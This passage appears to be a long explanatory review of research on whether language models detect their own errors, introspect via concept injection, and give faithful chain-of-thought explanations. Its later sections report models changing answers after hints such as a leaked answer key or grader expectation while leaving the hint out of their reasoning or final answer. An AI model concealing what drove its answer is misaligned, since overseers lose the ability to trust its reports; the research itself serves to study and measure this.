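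Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, asks whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, reads that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it had chosen. Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt is different, so Ackerman compared this with a neutral message saying that the response had been lost:

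lift = (change rate after "wrong" − change rate after "lost") ÷ (100% − change rate after "lost")

A model that changes 40% of its answers after the neutral message and 70% after hearing that it was wrong has a lift of 30/60, or 0.5. The best models reached about 0.5. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an effect on both multiple-choice sets that simpler strategies, such as picking at random or adding noise, could not explain. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so a model's ability to judge whether it will be right seems to be different from its ability to know what it will say.

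More recent models vary just as widely. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. A model's score is the percentage of wrong answers it withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws answers at random scores zero.

| Model | Average score | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 | Withdraws mostly wrong answers |
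| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 | Withdraws mostly wrong answers |
| Qwen 80B Think | +1.5 | Keeps nearly everything |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | Keeps nearly everything |

DeepSeek R1 did the opposite of Gemini and withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right on most tasks. R1 and Qwen 80B Think are both reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, so reasoning at length evidently doesn't lead models to treat their own answers in the same way.

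The averages are less reliable than they look because accurate models make few errors that they could withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +93 on a task in which it got 86 of 88 items right, so its withdrawal rate for errors there depends on two answers. Without that task, its average would drop to about +26. Cacioli also reports that the most accurate models were roughly the least selective, but that ranking is based on few errors and a single run per model, so it needs repeating.

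### Errors in the model's own text

Doubting an answer helps only if the model then acts on the doubt. In 2023, several groups reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Jie Huang and colleagues disputed this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). They pointed out that some of the successful experiments had used the answer key to decide when a model should try again, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. Without the answer key, reviewing did not improve performance on reasoning problems and often made it worse. Gemma's gain on trivia doesn't contradict this, because the tasks differ and Gemma mostly didn't change the answers it had accepted.

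A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not apply it. To tell these apart, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in their own reply and in the user's message. In one example, where the question was what 1 + 1 equals, Tsui inserted "The answer is 3" into the model's reply, and the model ended its turn without correcting it. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model explained that the answer was 2.

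Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer in each case:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that do not reason at length was 64.5%. The tests included trivial questions, word problems with inserted mistakes, and solutions to math problems in which other language models had made real mistakes. Two commercial models did somewhat better, with blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

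The same network judges both versions of the error with the same knowledge, so the explanation can't be a more independent view of the evidence, as it may be when a friend catches a person's errors.

But a user's message also calls for a response, and pointing out a mistake is a natural one. A model that has just written "The answer is 3" has finished its task, and nothing prompts it to comment. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who wrote the error from where it comes in the conversation, and attributes the blind spot to conversational role rather than authorship. A model with a large blind spot might therefore still reject its wrong answer if asked to check it, as Gemma did with about a third of its errors.

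The inserted errors are also not the model's own, and some are so simple that the model would never have made them. For a more realistic test, Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. (The formula is no use here. The models had by definition corrected none of these errors in their own text, so the blind spot would always be 100%.)

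Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. Even that bound may be slightly too high, because a model can also get the right answer by chance when it meets a question in a new setting. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, almost 30% of models' answers differed from their earlier answers to the same questions. Models still left around nine out of ten natural errors uncorrected when the errors appeared to be someone else's. For most of these, the model may not have known the right answer, just as a person who doesn't know how to spell "separate" may reread "seperate" and see nothing wrong.

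### What the word "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table compares how often models and reasoning versions of the same models recovered from errors in their own replies.

| Model | Normal | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
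| Qwen3 235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

The models clearly had the knowledge to fix these errors, but the test did not show that they could notice the errors unaided, because "Wait" hints that something is wrong. Every reply in the benchmark contained an error, so a model that treated every reply as wrong would have done well. In ordinary use most replies may be right, and prompting a model to reconsider could make it abandon some correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that reviewing without the answer key often made results worse, which is a reason to take that risk seriously.

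### Does training explain the blind spot?

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the texts that developers use to train chat models. These are mostly polished answers, which rarely contain words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example in four widely used collections had none. Developers also train models on texts written by reasoning models, and there the typical example had 30 such words in one collection and 170 in another. A model trained only on polished answers has seen few cases in which a writer makes a mistake and then takes it back.

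To test this, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the first of those two collections. The average blind spot shrank by 76%.

| Type of error | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Recovery from errors in its own reply, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% | 61.9% |
| Word problems | 97.1% | 34.7% | 36.3% |
| Real errors in mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% | 23.2% |

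After training, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own word problems, whereas the original model, with a blind spot of 97.1%, could have recovered from at most 2.9%. These results therefore can't be explained by the model getting worse at correcting users, which would also shrink the blind spot because it is a ratio. But a model with a small blind spot may still leave most of its errors uncorrected, and the trained model failed to correct more than three quarters of the real errors in mathematics.

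More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. This is good evidence that training can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that a lack of such examples caused it, because the new habit could also compensate for a problem that had another cause.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by comparing their activations when an error was in the model's own reply with their activations when the same error was in the user's message. Shifting the activations in one layer toward the "user" pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, without any change to the text. A pattern taken from word problems also increased correction on other material. When Tsui shifted the activations too far, Llama sometimes printed the marker that opens an assistant's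 turn before making the correction, as though it were replying to someone else.

Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction. Models seem to have at least two routes to self-correction, one that depends on whose turn the error appears in and another that starts once the text contains a word of doubt. Training data could plausibly shape both.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, instead attribute the blind spot to the network amplifying its own errors as it generates text. Their mathematics doesn't support this explanation. Their formula for how strong a hint such as "Wait" must be implies that, whenever there is a blind spot, any hint would remove it. Their proof also derives the reverse of the inequality they set out to prove.

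### Models that correct themselves while reasoning

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. On two of the three sets, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning texts was slightly better at recovering from errors in its own replies than from errors in users' messages. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, and showed the blind spot only without it. Both modes use the same parameters, so the models still had the ability to correct themselves when not reasoning, and the prompt format determined whether they used it.

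When a reasoning model writes "wait" and rechecks a step, it is working from text that anyone else could read. It may find a wrongly carried digit by checking the sum, as another reader could. It is less clear what prompts the model to write "wait" at that point. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it could be the same internal signal they found at the line break, but they did not test this hypothesis.

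Reviewing one's reasoning can also entrench an error. Liu and colleagues describe research in which reasoning models stated falsehoods with high confidence, then reinforced the mistake when they reflected on their answers. A model that starts from a false premise can check every later step and find each one correct.

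## Can language models observe their own internal states?

A model that rejects its own wrong answer may only be judging the text, as it would judge anyone else's. To find out whether a model can observe its own internal states, researchers need questions that nobody could answer from the text alone. Some researchers ask a model to predict its own behavior, and others change its activations without telling it and ask whether it notices.

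### Predicting one's own behavior

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior. The researchers trained the first model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply to a certain prompt would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They then asked the second model the same questions about the first. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, and it still predicted itself well after further training had changed its behavior. But the researchers could produce this ability only on simple tasks.

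The second model had learned from the first one's behavior, so the first seems to have had information that the second lacked. But the first model may have produced its reply internally and checked what that reply favored. This method would be useless for catching errors, because a model that predicts its answer by producing it will repeat any mistake in the answer and have no new reason to doubt it.

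Self-prediction also may not meet the stricter standard that Song and colleagues set in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). An outsider could do as well, with about the same amount of computation, by giving the model the prompt and reading the reply.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) found no sign of privileged access in models without special training. One measure of a model's grammatical knowledge is whether it gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". The researchers also asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with these probabilities. If a model consulted its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's probabilities, but they did not.

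In other tests, researchers ask models about quantities computed from the models' activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models texts that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as a text saying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how prominent the learned answer was in the activations, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level after seeing some examples. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form in which they enter the network. The classifier was right 57% of the time, so the model could have succeeded without access to its later activations. Singh and colleagues suspect that both the model and the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

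### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ruled out clues of this kind by changing a model's activations while leaving its text alone. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average from the recording for "bread". The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for the concept.
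3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the vector to the model's activations while it processes the question and writes its reply:

new activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

Lindsey, who works at Claude's developer, Anthropic, counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named it correctly. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to mention it. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied that there was an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. Any reader of the reply could also have noticed that the word was out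 of place.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, though that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

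Researchers can check only whether the model detected an injection and named the concept correctly. When Opus 4.1 called a concept "overly intense", the experiment offered no way to verify that description, and Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated. The model also did much worse when it had no reason to expect an injection. Asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

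### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. Users of Claude can write the beginning of its reply, and the model then treats those words as its own earlier output. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident.

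Lindsey next injected the concept of bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced word appeared. The model then often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one example it gave the reason confidently, and in another it seemed to find its reason bizarre and retracted it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect as injecting the matching one, which suggests that the effect required more than just any disturbance. The model also did not accept the forced word when he injected the matching concept after it, while the model processed the question about the word. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it read. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it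 to some degree. It was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

To judge whether it meant to write a word, a model could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, or it could consult its activations from the time, which already reflect the word it was about to write. The text was the same with and without the injection, so rereading alone should have produced the same verdict in both cases. Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activations.

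This seems right, but those activations need not be a record of its intention. The injection may have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the sentence now seems related to bread, then "bread" is a sensible reply, whether or not the model had been about to say it. Copying the sentence correctly does not rule this out. Either way, the model relied on internal information that an observer with only the text did not have.

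People in the choice-blindness experiments mostly accepted a photograph they had not chosen and gave reasons for choosing it. Opus 4.1 did better at first because it disowned a word it had not chosen, but it too invented reasons after Lindsey changed the evidence about its earlier state. It also had the advantage of being asked directly about the word. In Tsui's tests, models often did not correct errors inserted into their replies when nobody asked about them.

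Comparing output with intention can catch slips but not mistaken beliefs. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" matches its intention. Slips occur in language models when, for example, sampling at a high temperature selects an unlikely token. But the experiment used a very obvious slip, an unrelated word in answer to a simple question. It does not show that a model would detect a wrong digit to which it had assigned nearly as high a probability as the right one.

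### Is it just a tendency to say yes?

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that an injection can make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, more inclined to answer yes to any question, including one about injections. They measured this by subtracting the model's score for the token "NO" from its score for "YES". The difference was −3.96 without an injection, a clear preference for "NO", and a strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. If any rise counts as detection, the model was 97.3% accurate.

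The same injection raised the difference by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so introspection is not needed to explain the result. The word "detection" also overstates the result, because the shift of 3.19 only raised the difference from −3.96 to −0.77, and the model still favored "NO" on average.

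Results from larger models are harder to dismiss as a general bias toward answering yes. Lindsey injected concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated questions whose answer was no, and it did not say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found little general bias in Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, but found a bias that depended on the wording. At many layers, the injected model was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this problem was smaller, a strong injection led it to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

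At the better layers, the model reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these claims, so a bias toward saying yes cannot explain all of its detections. But a lack of false alarms when nothing is injected is not enough to show that the detections are genuine, because the injection itself can make the model more likely to say yes.

### Finding the altered sentence

In a second experiment, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it identified the stronger one up to 83% of the time. Neither task used yes-or-no questions, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the results.

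Both abilities appeared only when the injection was in the early layers. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the model needs the remaining layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, and that the network meanwhile dampens the disturbance. An injection near the end leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

It is less clear how much self-knowledge the task requires. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, whose developer has released copies saved throughout its training. The researchers injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector at the same layer, and compared the model's answers with those of a probe that read its activations just before it answered.

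| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported here |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is 11.1%, so early in training the model could not report a location that a probe could decode almost perfectly from its activations. This gap resembles the gap between probes and stated confidence. The comparison favors the probe because it had learned from 288 labeled examples, while the model had received none.

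The first row is more surprising because a network with random weights has learned nothing about language or itself, yet its activations contained some information about which sentence the researchers had altered. Attention, which mixes information from earlier in the text into later tokens, carries traces of the disturbance forward even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can report the location by reading an easily available trace, without a general ability to inspect its own computation.

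They also found that the trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the injection at layer 6 instead of the first layer. A failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model is generally unable to do the task, and a success may not generalize to other layers.

### Noticing without naming

A language model can detect an injected thought without correctly naming it. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's best rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. These figures exclude incoherent replies. Neither model reported a thought in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

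When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, but it made up only 21.3% of them.

Three further experiments separate noticing from naming:

- The researchers put the concept's name in the model's short reply before the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by no more than 11.4.
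- They stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- They measured where the name appeared in the reply. Wrong names came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When models name the right concept, it is mainly because the continuing injection makes them more likely to talk about it. The researchers compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice a result and then supply a plausible explanation for it. A model's answer of "apple" is not a very plausible explanation, but in both cases the explanation comes from general expectations rather than from the cause.

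However, some information about the concept survives in the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and measured how much the model's choice revealed about which concept it was. With a helpful prompt, the choices conveyed 1.05 bits, about a third of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that this rules out the possibility that the model was responding to generic noise. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more likely to appear in the answer without the model recognizing it as injected.

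### Injections and odd prompts

In a typical injection experiment, the researcher injects a concept in some trials and does nothing unusual in the others. A model that can tell only that something is odd will do as well as one that can tell that its activations have changed. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which they left the activations alone and put a series of instructions in the prompt. These told the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it. They then asked the usual question about injected thoughts. The table shows how Gemma 3 27B answered.

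| What the researchers did | Gemma reported an injected thought |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% |
| Told the model to dwell on a concept | 48.5% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when given an odd prompt with no injection as when there was a real injection. The rates varied widely between concepts. Without the odd-prompt condition, the experiment would have looked like a modest success with no false alarms.

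The question was a little unfair because the model could choose only between an injected thought and none. A model that detects a focus on olives, and has been told that a researcher can inject thoughts, may reasonably choose the first. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version that offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. Models still failed to distinguish reliably between injected thoughts and prompt manipulation.

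The failure was not always complete. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injection on 40.2% of trials that had one, compared with 17.3% of trials with an odd prompt and 11.7% of ordinary trials. But it attributed almost as many real injections (37.6%) to the prompt, and the researchers had chosen the layer and strength at which it did best.

Even with this result, researchers disagree about what introspection is. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) rejects the idea that detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. It holds that a model that detects an internal change has introspective access if its report depends on that change, does not rely on the model reading its own output, and does not merely translate the change into an answer. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents the state as its own.

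A general alarm could be enough to detect errors, whether or not it represents the model's internal states as internal states. The more serious problem is that strange prompts set it off. Ordinary users write many strange prompts, and the answers to them can still be correct.

### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the process behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. They broke the activity of the network's layers down into features, which are recurring patterns that often have a recognizable meaning, and found two groups of features involved in producing the reports.

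The first group, "evidence carriers", responds soon after the injection. It contains hundreds of thousands of features, each of which reacts to changes in a particular direction. Some are tied to a subject. For example, features for geological terms respond to an injection of "granite". The second group, "gates", lies in later layers and pushes the model to answer "No". The gates are active by default. When an injection activates enough evidence carriers, the carriers suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes".

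The researchers tested this by intervening on the features. On trials with an injection, resetting the gates to their usual values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers copied the suppressed values into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on naming. It reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2% in a test where the researchers began the reply and the model only had to supply the name.

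This fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation of noticing and naming, but it also shows that detection depends on content at some stages. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which all converge on the same gates, and the gates pass on little more than whether to say "No". This mechanism also explains why models notice some concepts much better than others. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments", probably because "monuments" did not suppress the gates enough.

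The mechanism is more complicated than a general push toward "Yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their vectors and, separately, its opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection, which could not happen if detection depended on a single direction in the activations.

The ability also depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma reported a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on about 40% of trials with one, so its reports could not be used to tell whether a concept had been injected. In OLMo, the ability appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one. Training OLMo to imitate good answers was not enough. The base OLMo model in Rubin and colleagues' experiment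 could still find an altered sentence, so locating a change and deciding whether there was one must be different skills. Nobody injects concepts during normal training, so the mechanism presumably developed for some other purpose, which remains unknown.

Training can also keep a model from reporting what it detects. Developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. As with people who press an error button too rarely, this may reflect a lower threshold for saying yes rather than better detection. The new rates give a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.8. The original model would have had the same sensitivity if its true false-alarm rate had been about one in a thousand, and observing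 no false alarms can't rule out that rate unless the number of trials is very large.

### What a model can put into words

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model detects and what it reports. They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation, and later asked about it. Qwen nearly always denied the injection. The researchers then used a logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They found clear signs of detection in the middle layers that faded in the final layers. A document arguing that AI systems can introspect raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has detected nothing.

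In a July 2026 study, Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model can put only a small set of its internal representations into words, and that much more processing takes place outside this set. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which is based on a table of derivatives showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. This kind of lens can relate a middle layer's activations to their effects on later output, whereas the logit lens treats those activations as if they were already the output.

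They also reported signs that a model registers a bug or a lapse of its own. These signs may be more relevant to errors than a response to an injection, because nobody has to plant the disturbance. But noticing a bug in code is mainly a judgment about the code, which another reader could make. A signal of the model's own lapse is better evidence of self-observation, provided that it appears before the model has written enough for a reader to notice the lapse too. Even then, a model that could put the representation into words might not mention the lapse or correct it.

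The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote a commentary on this work, proposed a similar division in people in 2001. In their theory, the brain contains many specialized processes that run unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace", which makes it available to many of these processes at once, including those that produce speech. The typists whose fingers slowed down after errors they did not report may be an example of processing outside this workspace. If a model has a comparable division, it could react to a mistake in a way that a probe can detect, yet be unable to report the mistake. The comparison is about how information flows and does not settle whether a model experiences anything.

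### From injected thoughts to ordinary mistakes

An injection forces activations away from the values that the context would produce, which an ordinary mistake usually does not do. When a model has learned a false fact, its activations while stating that fact are the normal result of its training, so the evidence carriers in Gemma might have nothing to respond to. The same applies to a reasoning error that the model would make every time, because it has no better version of the reasoning to compare with the one it used.

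The injections in these experiments are also large. In Rubin and colleagues' main test, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector, and the model still had trouble locating it when they added it a few layers later. Nobody knows how large the disturbance is when a model makes an ordinary error, such as carrying a digit wrongly. Lindsey acknowledges that concept injection puts models in a situation they never encounter in training or use, and it is unclear how the results apply to more natural conditions.

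Even when a model correctly detects that something is unusual, this does not identify which step went wrong or why. If the model wrongly answers "apple" when asked what is unusual, the user would look for the error in the wrong place.

Slips are the most likely exception. If a model wrote something other than what its activations were preparing, the mismatch would resemble the one in the disowned-word experiment, so the same check might catch it.

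Without injecting anything, researchers could test how far detecting injected thoughts overlaps with detecting mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal in Gemma 3 27B that predicts which of its wrong trivia answers it will reject. In the same model, Macar and colleagues found gates that become less active when a thought is injected. If the gates also become less active after wrong answers that the model goes on to reject, the two abilities probably share some machinery. If they do not, success at detecting injections is weak evidence that a model can catch its own errors.

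## Do language models' explanations say what misled them?

A language model will usually give a clear and sensible account of how it reached an answer. Some researchers have checked these accounts by tracing the computation inside the network. Others have introduced something to influence the answer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it.

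### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. When it has to give the sum of 36 and 59 without writing out any working, it follows two routes at the same time:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a total near 92.
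- The other route finds only the last digit. The model has memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model answers 95. It never carries a digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features active as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how models learn. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts. It learns to do sums through adjustments to the network that make correct answers more likely, and nothing in this process makes the explanation match the calculation.

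The answer was right in this case, but the same mismatch could hide the cause of a wrong answer. If the estimate had been near 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85. If someone then asked the model what went wrong, its explanation might well be that it forgot to carry the 1. That mistake would also give 85, because 3 plus 5 is 8. Like the diner's story about the misread 27, this explanation would fit the wrong total exactly but describe a step that never happened.

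The tracing method has limits. It replaces parts of the network with a simplified copy that is easier to interpret, and it gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But other models also seem to add in ways that nobody learns at school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by manipulating the spirals. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds remainders for several divisors in parallel. For 36 + 59, the remainders after dividing by 2 are 0 and 1, which add to 1. The remainders after dividing by 10 are 6 and 9, which add to 15, leaving 5. These findings make it more plausible that a model can add without carrying, though they don't confirm the two routes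 in Claude.

### Planting a hint

A chain of thought might be more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and takes it as input when producing the answer. This makes it more like thinking aloud. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what led to the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding a biasing feature to the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers to example questions. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the researchers compared similar cases that differed only in this feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention it, so the answers must have depended on something the written reasoning left out.

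In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues made the test more systematic by adding six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which a hint had influenced the answer (described in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

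Young repeated the experiment with 12 comparable or newer models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened in about a third of the runs in which a written hint named the wrong answer, or 10,276 times. Young then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

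| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

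Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young points out that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the provider may have updated the model, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model had become more honest.

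Which hints models acknowledge most often also depends on the experiment. In Young's results, models acknowledged a grading program more often than a professor's opinion. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse, acknowledging an expert's opinion 60% of the time and a leaked grading function 0% of the time. So no single percentage describes how often models reveal what influenced them.

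Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of acknowledgment. Young also used a looser method, which counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said". By this method, models acknowledged the professor's opinion 97.3% of the time instead of 53.9%. The judge often didn't find that the models' reasoning relied on the professor, even when they mentioned him. A model might write that the professor favors B, say it will check for itself, and then find reasons for B. Someone looking for the cause of the mistake would see that the model mentioned the hint but didn't blame it. Similarly, the students who disliked the cold teacher's accent had noticed his manner but didn't blame it.

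Users who read only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the information, but they may have left the hint out along with most of their other reasoning, since final answers are usually short summaries and nobody had asked the models what influenced them.

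### What an unmentioned hint shows

A model may fail to mention a hint because the hint made no difference. METR, a research group, raised this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The early Anthropic test counted a model as having used a hint if it got a question wrong without the hint and right with it. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice without any hints. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. A model given a hint could likewise have switched to the right answer by chance, without using the hint.

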